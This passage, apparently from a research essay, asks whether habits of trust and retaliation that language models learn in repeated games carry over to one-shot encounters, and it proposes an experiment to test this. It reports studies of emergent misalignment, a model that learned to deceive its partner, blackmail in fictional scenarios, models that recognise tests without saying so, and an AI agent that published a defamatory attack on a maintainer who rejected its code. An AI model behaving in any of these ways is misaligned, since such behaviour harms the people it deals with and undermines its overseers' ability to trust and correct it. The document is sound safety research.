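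The study did not test whether training carries over to a one-shot encounter, because none of the models' weights changed and the final game was also repeated. It is more relevant to agents that keep notes. A seller's agent might write after each long negotiation that waiting works because the other side always comes back with a better offer. If it reads that note before a single sale to a passing buyer, it may hold out for an offer that never comes. The owner could fix this by deleting the note.

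Training and interaction can also combine to produce cooperation. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned one agent to cooperate and found that cooperation spread to untrained agents as they interacted with it. Their cooperation arose from the interaction, so it would not be a disposition learned in training, even if it looked the same to an observer.

### How far other training spreads

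Research outside game theory suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training.

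The content of the code was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the model produced the same code but did not become malicious elsewhere. Betley and colleagues conclude that what spreads depends on the intent the training examples imply.

Games may work in a similar way. A model that defects because the prompt tells it to maximise its points is doing what the user asked, like the model that writes insecure code for a class. The small Qwen model that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B also learned to lie about the rules to a partner that believed the lie. Such deception implies worse intent, so it might spread further than defection. Nobody seems to have tested this. The training methods also differ, since Betley and colleagues' models learned to copy prepared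 answers, whereas the Qwen model learned from a score.

Betley and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when a question resembled the training data. Asking the model to answer in code, for example, made malicious answers more common. If habits from games follow the same pattern, they should appear most clearly in one-shot games laid out like the training games, and more weakly in a conversation about a bicycle. A test that used only familiar-looking games would then overstate the carry-over to real sales.

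Models can learn to misbehave only when a particular word is present. Similarly, a model trained on long games might be trusting only when the prompt mentions earlier rounds. Single-round tests would then miss the disposition, even though it was strong.

Model size also matters. The malicious answers were nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% of cases in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. For their training on repeated games, Tennant and colleagues and Singh used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If habits from games also spread further in more capable models, these experiments may understate the effect. However, more capable models are also better at recognising a one-shot game, which could counteract this effect.

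Training often spreads much less than this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could reach their goals by unethical means such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1%.

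Training on these near-copies of the test still didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked better. With less than a twentieth as much text, they reduced misbehaviour on the original test by as much as the largest set of near-copies did, and the resulting model also did best in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

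A record of moves in a game doesn't include the reasons for them, so on this evidence it might teach a model little beyond the game. But some models write out their reasoning during reinforcement learning, and what they carry over to other situations may depend on which reasons lead to high scores. Against tit-for-tat, a model earns the same points whether it reasons "I cooperate because this partner can retaliate" or "I cooperate because I shouldn't betray people who trust me", but only the second reason gives it grounds for being generous to someone it will never meet again. Kutasov and colleagues used carefully written examples of reasons, so it is uncertain whether reasons that a model invents while playing would have a comparable effect.

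Their work also suggests that a disposition may fail to carry over to a new setting for superficial reasons. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, and it didn't generalise well to tasks that involved software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in those tasks, even though the model didn't need the tools in the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. A trusting habit learned in text-only games might likewise disappear when a company gives the model a new name and tools for running sales.

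### The untested links

None of the game studies combines training on repeated play, a one-shot test with a stranger and a control for the effect of repetition.

| Study | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | Choices learned in one repeated game can appear in others | One-shot dilemmas, and whether the model learned more than a label |
| Singh | Moral rewards in a repeated game can change a large model's moral judgements | Trust and retaliation towards a stranger, and the effect of repetition itself |
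| *Pedagogical Games* | Training on numerical group games can reduce harm outside games | Whether single-round group games would do the same |
| Lu and colleagues | Training on single-play games can change repeated play | Carry-over from repeated play to single encounters |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Written lessons from short games can mislead models in a longer one | Any change stored in the weights |

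These findings come from training with different rewards, so together they do not show that dispositions learned in repeated games carry over to one-shot encounters. Piche and colleagues showed that repeated training can produce reciprocating models, but they used Advantage Alignment, which credits a move partly for its effect on the partner. Tennant and colleagues showed that trained choices can appear in new games, and *Pedagogical Games* showed that the effects of game training can extend beyond games, but both studies used moral rewards. A model rewarded for the combined score, or for avoiding harm, could learn to cooperate with strangers without ever having had a long-term partner.

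## What a misplaced default costs: unwarranted trust and pointless retaliation

Suppose a model has learned in long games to open by cooperating, and does so with a stranger it will never meet again. With the payoffs from the first section, the model scores 1 point less than if it had defected and the stranger scores 3 points more, whatever the stranger does, so their combined score is 2 points higher.

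Whether this is an error depends on whose points count. An agent usually acts for a principal, the person or company it works for. If only the principal's points count, the agent has lost a point by not defecting. If both parties' points count equally, the agent chose correctly, because defecting would have gained the principal 1 point and lost the other party 3. Many principals care about the other party's points, but less than their own. An owner who would tell a buyer in person that the bicycle's gears slip loses nothing they value when their agent does so.

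The two players may not be the only ones affected. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, put nine models in repeated dilemmas with a moral side. In one, two AI companies each decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it captures 75% of the new users, but if both do, each ends up with fewer users than if neither had. Cooperating, which here means not using the data, also protects the users, who make no decisions in the game.

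GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time when these games had no moral content and 68% of the time when they did. Its payoff, on a scale from the worst available result to the best, fell from 80% to 32%. The drop in payoff follows almost automatically from the rise in cooperation, because each opponent either always cooperated or always defected, so cooperating could not earn the model better treatment later. In some runs, a payoff below a cut-off ended the game. GPT-4o stayed above the cut-off in every risky round of the neutral games, but in only 54% of risky rounds when the games had moral content.

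A developer may also reach a different answer than a single owner would. The owner treats the other party's move as fixed, but the default a developer trains into a model governs every copy, including copies that meet each other. Let m be the share of encounters in which both agents are copies. If the developer changes the default from defection to cooperation, a copy scores 2 points more against another copy (3 instead of 1) and 1 point less against any other agent. Owners benefit on average when 2m > 1 − m, or m > 1/3.

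### When trust becomes expensive

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating scores 1 point less than defecting whether the partner cooperates or defects, but an agent's score still depends on whom it meets. If a fifth of its partners defect, an agent that always cooperates averages 2.4 points. If exploiters can identify the agent's model and seek it out, so that four fifths of its partners defect, it averages 0.6.

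In the trust game, sending money can go from the right choice to the wrong one when the mix of partners changes. In the human studies that Affonso cites, receivers return about 37% of the tripled money, so a sender who hands over $100 gets back $111 on average, a profit of $11. If exploiters who return nothing replace one in ten of those receivers, the average return falls to $99.90, a loss of 10 cents. A model that learned to trust among ordinary partners could therefore start losing money after a small change in who approaches it.

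Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured how much a deceiver can gain at the expense of a cooperative group. They used copies of Gemma-3-12B in a four-player public goods game, where agents either harvested apples for themselves or did the cleaning that kept the apples growing. They prompted three agents not to deceive or take advantage of others, and the fourth to do both. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 points a round and the others earned 2.14 each. When the agents could send messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and the others 1.38 each.

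In the same researchers' two-player prisoner's dilemma, deception did not help the deceiver. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a partner with neutral instructions, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 against each other. The results differ because a player in a pair can stop cooperating with a partner who cheated it, whereas everyone in the group game shares the apples. Both games lasted 30 rounds, so neither tested a one-shot encounter. But a one-shot encounter removes the protection that worked in pairs, because the victim has no later round in which to stop cooperating.

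High stakes also weaken the argument from unequal errors. In the earlier example, cooperating in the first round gave up 1 point and secured seven later rounds worth 2 points each, provided the relationship continued. If the first deal is k times as large as the later ones, cooperating means giving up k points, while the later rounds are still worth 14. Cooperation is then better only if the chance that the relationship continues is above k/14. For a first deal seven times the usual size, that chance must exceed one half. Beyond fourteen times, defecting earns more even if the agent is certain to meet the partner again. A model trained only on games with equal stakes in every round would have had no opportunity to learn this.

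Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If a thousand different agents each have a 5% chance of falling for a trick, about fifty of them will. If the thousand are copies, a trick that works on one will probably work on nearly all, so exploiters have more reason to look for one. An exploiter who spends $10,000 finding a trick that yields $3 per victim loses money against a thousand copies but makes almost $3 million against a million. The small Qwen model that learned to lie to GPT-OSS-120B did so by trial and error, without anyone telling it to. But a developer who notices a weakness can fix every copy at once.

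### Retaliation without a next round

In the ultimatum game, a responder who retaliates by refusing $20 out of $100 loses $20 and costs the proposer $80. In repeated bargaining, the responder recovers the $20 if the refusal raises just one later offer from $20 to $40, but in a single encounter there is no later offer to raise. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes such refusals as altruistic punishment, which can benefit a group by discouraging selfishness at the punisher's expense.

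Players can also pay directly to reduce someone else's earnings. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* gives the payoffs for a typical public goods game. Four players start with 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the common pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player contributes nothing, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24.

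Suppose one of the contributors now spends 20 of its 24 tokens on punishing the free rider. Each token that the free rider later adds to the pot returns 0.4 tokens to the punisher, so the punisher breaks even only if those later contributions rise by

20 / 0.4 = 50 tokens.

A player can contribute at most 20 tokens a round, so contributing an extra 50 takes the free rider more than two full rounds of contributions they would otherwise have withheld. The other two contributors also receive 20 tokens each from the extra 50 without paying to punish, so each player would do better to let someone else do it. If there are no later rounds, the punisher loses 20 tokens and gets nothing back.

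Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that participants punished free riders heavily even when it was costly and brought them no material benefit. As *When Punishment Pays* points out, punishment can target the free rider alone, while withholding contributions can't. Groups therefore need a separate means of punishment.

An agent might also defect first because of what other parties did earlier. A seller's agent that several buyers have misled might conceal the slipping gears from the next one, who has misled nobody. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the agent a point and loses the new buyer 3, so a principal who cares only about their own points has no reason to object. In the trust game, however, the same suspicion costs the principal money if most receivers are honest.

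| Response in a single encounter | Effect on the agent | Effect on the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting $20 out of $100 | Loses $20 | Loses $80 |
| Spending 20 tokens on punishment | Loses 20 tokens | Loses whatever the rules take away |
| Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma | Gains 1 point | Loses 3 points |
| Refusing to send $100 in the trust game | Forgoes $11 on average | Forgoes $189 on average |

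In a one-shot encounter, a self-interested agent always loses by retaliating if it has to give up points to do so, but not if it merely withholds cooperation that would have lowered its score. This makes carried-over retaliation harder to identify, because an agent that defects after seeing a stranger defect may be retaliating or maximising its points. Giving the agent the option to sacrifice points to punish the stranger separates the two motives, since an agent that only maximises its points would not take it.

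*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested costly punishment in anonymous one-shot games. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, which implies that o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time in a case where half of people would.

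People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and cost generally affected them less. The two reasoning models took more account of cost than the other two, while GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. The models also punished more when they had to rate their emotions first, so the procedure may have inflated the main results. These models are old, and nobody varied how much repeated play they had trained on, so their punishment could come from human writing about fairness. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment on people, long games increased this kind of punishment mainly when the target had been completely selfish.

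### How readily models retaliate and forgive

Repeated games can show how a model might retaliate against a stranger. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine. Relabelling the options, changing their order and adding cover stories made little difference.

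GPT-4's continued defection was the most profitable response, though it looks like a grudge. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points a round and exploiting a cooperator earned 10, so nine rounds of defection against this partner earned 90 points, while nine rounds of cooperation would have earned 72. When told in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected from the start. It resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. This is hard to explain as pure point-maximising, since exploiting a cooperator who makes mistakes still earns more. GPT-4 also did not adjust to the last round or to different continuation probabilities, so it might well have treated a one-shot encounter as it treated the long games, but the study included only repeated games.

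Newer models differ widely. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso classifies the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and Claude Opus 4.6 as closer to tit-for-tat. The figures don't establish that difference, because a perfect tit-for-tat player would also cooperate 0% of the time after a defection. A model shows a grudge only if it still refuses to cooperate after its partner has gone back to cooperating, as GPT-4 did. Some of the opponents also always defected, and a model gains nothing by forgiving them.

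*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports a more direct test of forgiveness, a 2026 experiment in which two agents repeatedly chose quantities and each one's profit fell as the other's quantity rose. In round 6, the researchers raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, and the model raised its own to 5. In round 7, they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75, the level that maximises joint profit. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. Under their profit formula, the model's most profitable response to 5.625 was about 4.69, so choosing 5 reduced its profit by only about 0.1 out of roughly 22. Two purely self-interested players would also settle on 5, so the model may just have stopped cooperating. The researchers found that concern for the other player shrank as fewer rounds remained, which would leave little of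 it for a one-shot encounter.

An agent can be more forgiving when its partner is able to explain a defection. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a random error reversed one move in ten, so an agent couldn't be sure that a defection was intended. After both had defected, agents with neutral instructions went back to cooperating 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. But *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes agents that promised to rebuild cooperation after a defection and then defected again. Some described the defecting option as the cooperative one, so they may have misread the payoffs rather than lied. In a one-shot encounter, an apology comes too late to restore cooperation, and a model that has learned to rely on messages to correct misunderstandings can't use them that way.

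Many models spend points on punishment even when it fails to raise contributions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models playing a repeated public goods game did so in a median of 97% of runs, spending a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. With the multiplier from the example above, each agent would need 6.25 extra tokens of contributions to recover those points. Instead, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two small Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

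*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of the models. Human free riders retaliated against the cooperators who had punished them, but among the models, the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was close to zero at every model size. The models' punishment therefore looks more like a rule that bad behaviour deserves a penalty than like retaliation learned from dealing with particular partners. Such a rule could operate in a one-shot encounter even if repeated interaction had not taught it.

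### A hostile answer to a refusal

In February 2026 an AI agent in public use published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code change. Shambaugh describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He had closed the change, submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun, under a policy that required a human who understood the code to take part. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information, and its post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Some of the details in the post were invented. In a second post, the agent listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

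The developer Willison (2026) also described the incident, noting that the agent had replied to the refusal with a link to its post. In a follow-up that the AI Incident Database republished, Shambaugh considered whether a person had ordered the attack, either in a prompt or in the document that set the agent's personality. The agent's operator then came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and had rotated between several AI models.

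Nothing in these accounts links the attack to training on repeated interaction. The agent switched between models, so it is hard to tell even which model's training mattered, and its instructions or the many angry blog posts in its training text could explain its behaviour equally well. The encounter wasn't one-shot either, because the dispute was public, the agent could submit more code, and Shambaugh believed the post was meant to shame him into accepting the change. The case shows that an agent's hostile response can harm someone outside any game, and that a principal may not learn of it in time to stop it.

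### What an agent loses without reciprocity

An agent that never trusts strangers avoids exploitation but misses profitable deals. If receivers in the trust game return the average human share, refusing to send $100 costs the sender $11 and the receiver $189. On Affonso's trust index, models ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, while people send about half of their money. A person who used GPT-5 Nano as an agent in such games would rarely be cheated or gain anything.

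Always accepting whatever is on offer can be costly too, because an encounter between strangers may not be one-shot as far as the model is concerned. A buyer who has never met this particular agent may have bargained with a hundred copies of it. Suppose that buyers offer $10 out of $100 to a model they know will accept anything, and $30 to one they know rejects less. Buyers who know nothing about the model offer $10. If a share h of buyers know how it behaves, a policy of rejecting low offers gains $20 from each of them and loses $10 on each of the others. The policy pays when

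20h > 10(1 − h), or h > 1/3.

A rejection that looks pointless in one sale may be part of a policy that benefits owners overall. This calculation doesn't apply if no one ever learns what the model does. In that case, accepting $10 is better than getting nothing.

Norms may also weaken if nobody enforces them. *Social Norms Human Cooperation* reports that in anonymous one-shot experiments, most people contribute more when others do, but a substantial minority never contribute anything. Without penalties for that minority, the rest have less reason to keep contributing. Cheating strangers becomes safer if people delegate more of their dealings to agents that ignore bad behaviour whenever there is no next round.

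Agents probably could not take over this role by punishing as people do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's rejection of an unfair offer lacks social meaning, because people regard enforcing norms as the responsibility of moral agents. If so, a person whose offer an agent rejects may learn nothing about fairness, even though the rejection cost the principal money. Punishment also failed to raise contributions among the models that bought it in repeated public goods games. An agent could still support a norm at lower cost by declining to deal with a known cheat when another seller offers the same price.

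## How to test a trained model for carry-over

The missing experiment would train copies of one language model in different ways, then test them in one-shot encounters with strangers. It would follow the two-stage design that Peysakhovich and Rand used on people, but researchers can control a model's history far more closely than a person's. Every copy starts with the same weights, and every test can start with an empty context, so anything a copy carries over must come from its training.

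*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) comes close to the right measurement. It reports how often agents cooperated with new partners after playing repeatedly within their own group. But those agents could read the history of their earlier games and were not trained on it, so the study did not test for a change in the weights.

### Four ways of training the copies

The copies that train on games would play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and earn reward only for their own points. A reward for the combined score or for moral moves could teach cooperation without any repetition. The experiment needs four groups of copies, or arms:

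- In the reciprocal arm, each copy plays long games against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, so cooperation pays.
- In the unresponsive arm, the games are just as long, but the partner replays moves recorded in the reciprocal arm, whatever the copy does. Partners cooperate equally often in both arms, but here defection always earns more.
- In the single-round arm, each copy meets a new partner every round and learns to cooperate as often as copies in the reciprocal arm do.
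- In the no-game arm, copies train for the same number of steps on tasks without a second party, such as mathematics problems.

Each game should end at random. If the copies knew which round was the last, training would reward them for defecting in it, and that would be practice for a one-shot encounter. With a continuation probability δ of 0.9, games last ten rounds on average. The prompt should state δ, as in *The Memory Curse*, where agents knew there was a 99% chance of another round.

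The single-round arm separates the effect of repetition from the effect of practice in cooperating. A copy that received only its own points in single rounds would learn to defect, so the experimenters have to add a reward for cooperating. In the reciprocal arm, a copy that cooperates gives up 1 point now and gains 3 points in the next round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, training gives those 3 points a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes them worth 2.43 points now. The single-round arm can immediately give a 2.43-point bonus for cooperating. Both arms then give a copy the same net reward for cooperating, 1.43 points, but only the reciprocal arm involves a partner who responds later. The experimenters can adjust the bonus if the cooperation rates still differ.

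The rules of the game must mention the bonus. Otherwise the copies would learn to cooperate in ordinary one-shot dilemmas, which is the behaviour being tested.

The test needs the no-game arm because any further training can change a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and then asked them unrelated questions. Training on correct advice alone lowered the rate at which one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Comparing game-trained copies only with the original model would confuse the effect of games with the effect of training in general.

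### What each view predicts

The table shows how often copies in each arm should cooperate with a stranger when the prompt makes clear that the encounter is one-shot.

| Arm | Repetition builds lasting defaults | A capable agent adapts | Rewards and cues decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Most often, even in unfamiliar tasks | As often as every other arm | More than the no-game arm, but only where the test resembles the training |
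| Unresponsive | Less than the no-game arm | As often as every other arm | Less than the no-game arm, but only where the test resembles the training |
| Single-round | Less than the reciprocal arm | As often as every other arm | About as often as the reciprocal arm, if the cues are equally familiar |
| No-game | Between the reciprocal and unresponsive arms | As often as every other arm | At the model's original level, apart from general effects of training |

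The comparison between the reciprocal and single-round arms matters most. If copies in both arms cooperate more than those in the no-game arm but do not differ from each other, practice in cooperating has changed the model and repetition has added nothing. If they do differ, familiarity with the prompts could be the reason, because only the single-round copies will have been trained on prompts that announce one round. To check this, researchers could run another version of the reciprocal arm that includes some single rounds with the bonus.

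A test can't distinguish the views if nearly every copy defects on it. Recent models defect this often when prompted to maximise their points, so some prompts should leave the goal open. Researchers could try scenarios on the original model and keep those in which it cooperates about half the time.

### Measuring trust, punishment and forgiveness separately

With a single cooperation score, a tester could miss opposite changes, such as more trust alongside more punishment. Li and Shirado used separate one-shot games for cooperation and punishment, and a test of carry-over can measure more kinds of behaviour separately.

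| Behaviour | What the copy decides | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | How much to give in a dictator game | The share given in each arm |
| Trust | How much to send in a trust game | The amount sent when the receiver can return money and when it can't |
| Punishment | Whether to pay to reduce the earnings of a stranger who took its money | The share of copies' decisions that are to pay |
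| Forgiveness | The same, after the stranger has given the money back | How far punishment falls |

Unlike choices in the dictator game, choices in the trust game depend on what the model expects its partner to do, so researchers should measure those expectations too. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes a method in which researchers showed a model a few past trust games, asked it to predict what a receiver would return, and fed its predictions into later prompts until the answers settled. The resulting expectations predicted the models' behaviour in separate trust games. If reciprocal copies send more money but also expect more back, the training may have changed what they believe about strangers without making them more willing to take a risk.

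A copy might also cooperate because it expects to meet the partner again. Researchers can ask whether it expects this on a separate branch of the conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the decision. Discarding every trial in which the copy wrongly expects another meeting could leave a different selection of trials in each arm. It would be safer to tell the copy, in a randomly chosen half of all trials, that the partner will not return and nobody will learn what happened.

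The way a prompt is written can change a model's behaviour more than training plausibly would. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told GPT-5.2 to be strategic and maximise its payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the layout of that instruction changed its cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, while the same kind of change altered another model's rate by 1 point. Testing each behaviour therefore requires many differently worded scenarios, with new labels in random order.

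Everyday tasks show whether a disposition reaches beyond games. For example, a copy of the model could sell a bicycle and have to decide whether to mention that its gears slip. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that could serve as a template for this part of the experiment. It tested agents with unfamiliar partners in unseen social situations, including haggling. The agents did poorly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms, so a low score in such a task may reflect a lack of skill. A clear choice, such as whether the seller discloses the fault, is easier to interpret than the final price.

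Testers should count failed answers separately. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a limit on answer length had made some models return nothing, and that their own software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. Training could make failed answers more common in some arms of an experiment than in others. Kaplan's fine-tuned reasoning models ran out of space at least once on 30% to 40% of questions, which the original model almost never did.

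### Varying the training and the reasoning

The values of γ and δ may determine the result, so researchers should vary them. Training favours cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner when γδ is above 1/3. At δ = 0.9, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 should therefore make the reciprocal copies defect, even though their games would be just as long.

A more informative comparison changes the length of the games but keeps γδ the same. For example, γδ is 0.54 whether γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.6 or γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, so a copy has the same reason to cooperate in both versions. But games average 2.5 rounds in the first version and ten in the second. If copies trained on the longer games are more generous to strangers after the same total number of rounds, repetition has an effect beyond the incentive it creates.

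Researchers should also mix ordinary one-shot games, in which defection earns more, into the reciprocal arm. These games could make up 0%, 10% or 50% of the arm's episodes. If repetition builds lasting defaults, carry-over should shrink only gradually as one-shot games become more common. To study how the amount of training affects carry-over, researchers can test versions of each copy saved partway through, which requires no extra training.

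Every copy should be tested both with and without written reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model would seek resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer only 1 percentage point less often than a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Even a few sentences of reasoning removed most of that gap.

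In Kaplan's study, which did not involve games, a large change appeared mainly when the model answered directly rather than reasoning first, possibly because the training examples contained no written reasoning. Testing in only one of these modes can therefore miss a large change. In the game experiment, researchers should train some copies of the model to answer directly and others to reason first, then test both kinds in both modes.

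To measure persistence, researchers would train the copies further on ordinary tasks, such as conversation and coding, and repeat the tests. The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young found that when two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change their maze agents' final preferences considerably. Some copies should therefore play the games before the ordinary training and others after it.

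### How many copies the experiment needs

Suppose single-round copies cooperate with strangers 50% of the time and reciprocal copies 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it must be 2.8 times its standard error. The variance of one yes-or-no decision near 50% is about 0.25, so with n independent trials in each arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). Setting 0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.5/n) gives

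n = 0.5 × (2.8/0.10)² = 392 trials per arm.

Trials from one copy are not independent, because some training runs produce more cooperative copies than others. If ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same copy, and each copy completes m trials, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 trials per copy and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each arm then needs 392 × 5.95 ≈ 2,330 trials, or 24 copies. Testing each copy more often hardly reduces the number of copies needed. With 1,000 trials per copy, an arm would still need 20.

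A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 means that copies' true cooperation rates typically differ from their average by about 11 percentage points, but they could differ much more. When Piche and colleagues trained eight copies with Advantage Alignment on their coin-splitting game, two became greedy. If three quarters of copies cooperated with strangers 95% of the time and the rest 5%, ρ would be about 0.76, and each arm would need roughly 300 copies. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ in a small pilot before fixing the sample size. Dropping the copies that failed to learn the intended behaviour would be a poor solution, because the remaining copies might differ between arms for reasons unrelated to repetition.

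The basic experiment needs only modest compute if the model is small. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the prisoner's dilemma in about six hours on one H100, a common AI chip. At that rate, four arms of 24 copies each would take about 576 hours, or 24 days on one chip. Testing every combination of three values each for γ, δ and the share of one-shot games would require 27 versions of the reciprocal arm, or 648 copies. Changing one setting at a time would require only six versions beyond the original, or 144 more copies.

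The 100 trials must also differ from one another. Kaplan found that correlation among paraphrases of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so ten scenarios reworded ten times provide much less information than 100 separate scenarios. Every copy should face the same scenarios, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as giving in the dictator game. If they tested five independent outcomes at the 5% level, they would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They should also report how large an effect a null result cannot rule out. With the sample above, an observed difference of zero would have a 90% confidence interval of about ±6 points. That would be evidence against a large carry-over effect, but not against one of 3 or 4 points.

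### Familiar games, recognisable tests and small models

If the copies recognise the prisoner's dilemma and give the textbook answer, their prior knowledge of the game can hide a difference between arms. Unfamiliar payoffs and everyday tasks reduce this risk. Prior knowledge alone can't create a difference, because every copy starts with the same knowledge.

It is harder to keep a copy from recognising that it is being tested. A test always has an observer, so a copy that realises it is in one has a reason to protect its reputation, even if it has been told that the encounter is anonymous.

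Current models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best.

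A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Searching the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have wrongly suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

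Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of the six models studied. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried the harder task of predicting from the model's earlier activity when the sign would appear, and none of their methods could do so reliably.

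Researchers can instead vary how much the scenarios look like tests, from payoff tables to ordinary sales messages, and check whether the difference between arms changes. Kaplan made a similar comparison across 30 questions and found almost no relationship between how much a question looked like a test and how far the answers had shifted. But nearly all such questions look somewhat like tests, so this check can't show how a model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

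Small models may also be poor substitutes for large ones. They might carry a habit over because they can't understand the rules, whereas a larger model would adapt. Each copy should therefore answer factual questions about the payoffs and the number of rounds. Training several sizes from the same model family would show whether carry-over grows or shrinks with capability, although a trend among small models may not continue in the largest ones.

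### Mixing long and single encounters as a remedy

If the experiment finds carry-over, developers could train models on a mixture of long relationships and single encounters. A model would then get more reward by checking which kind of interaction it is in than by treating every partner alike.

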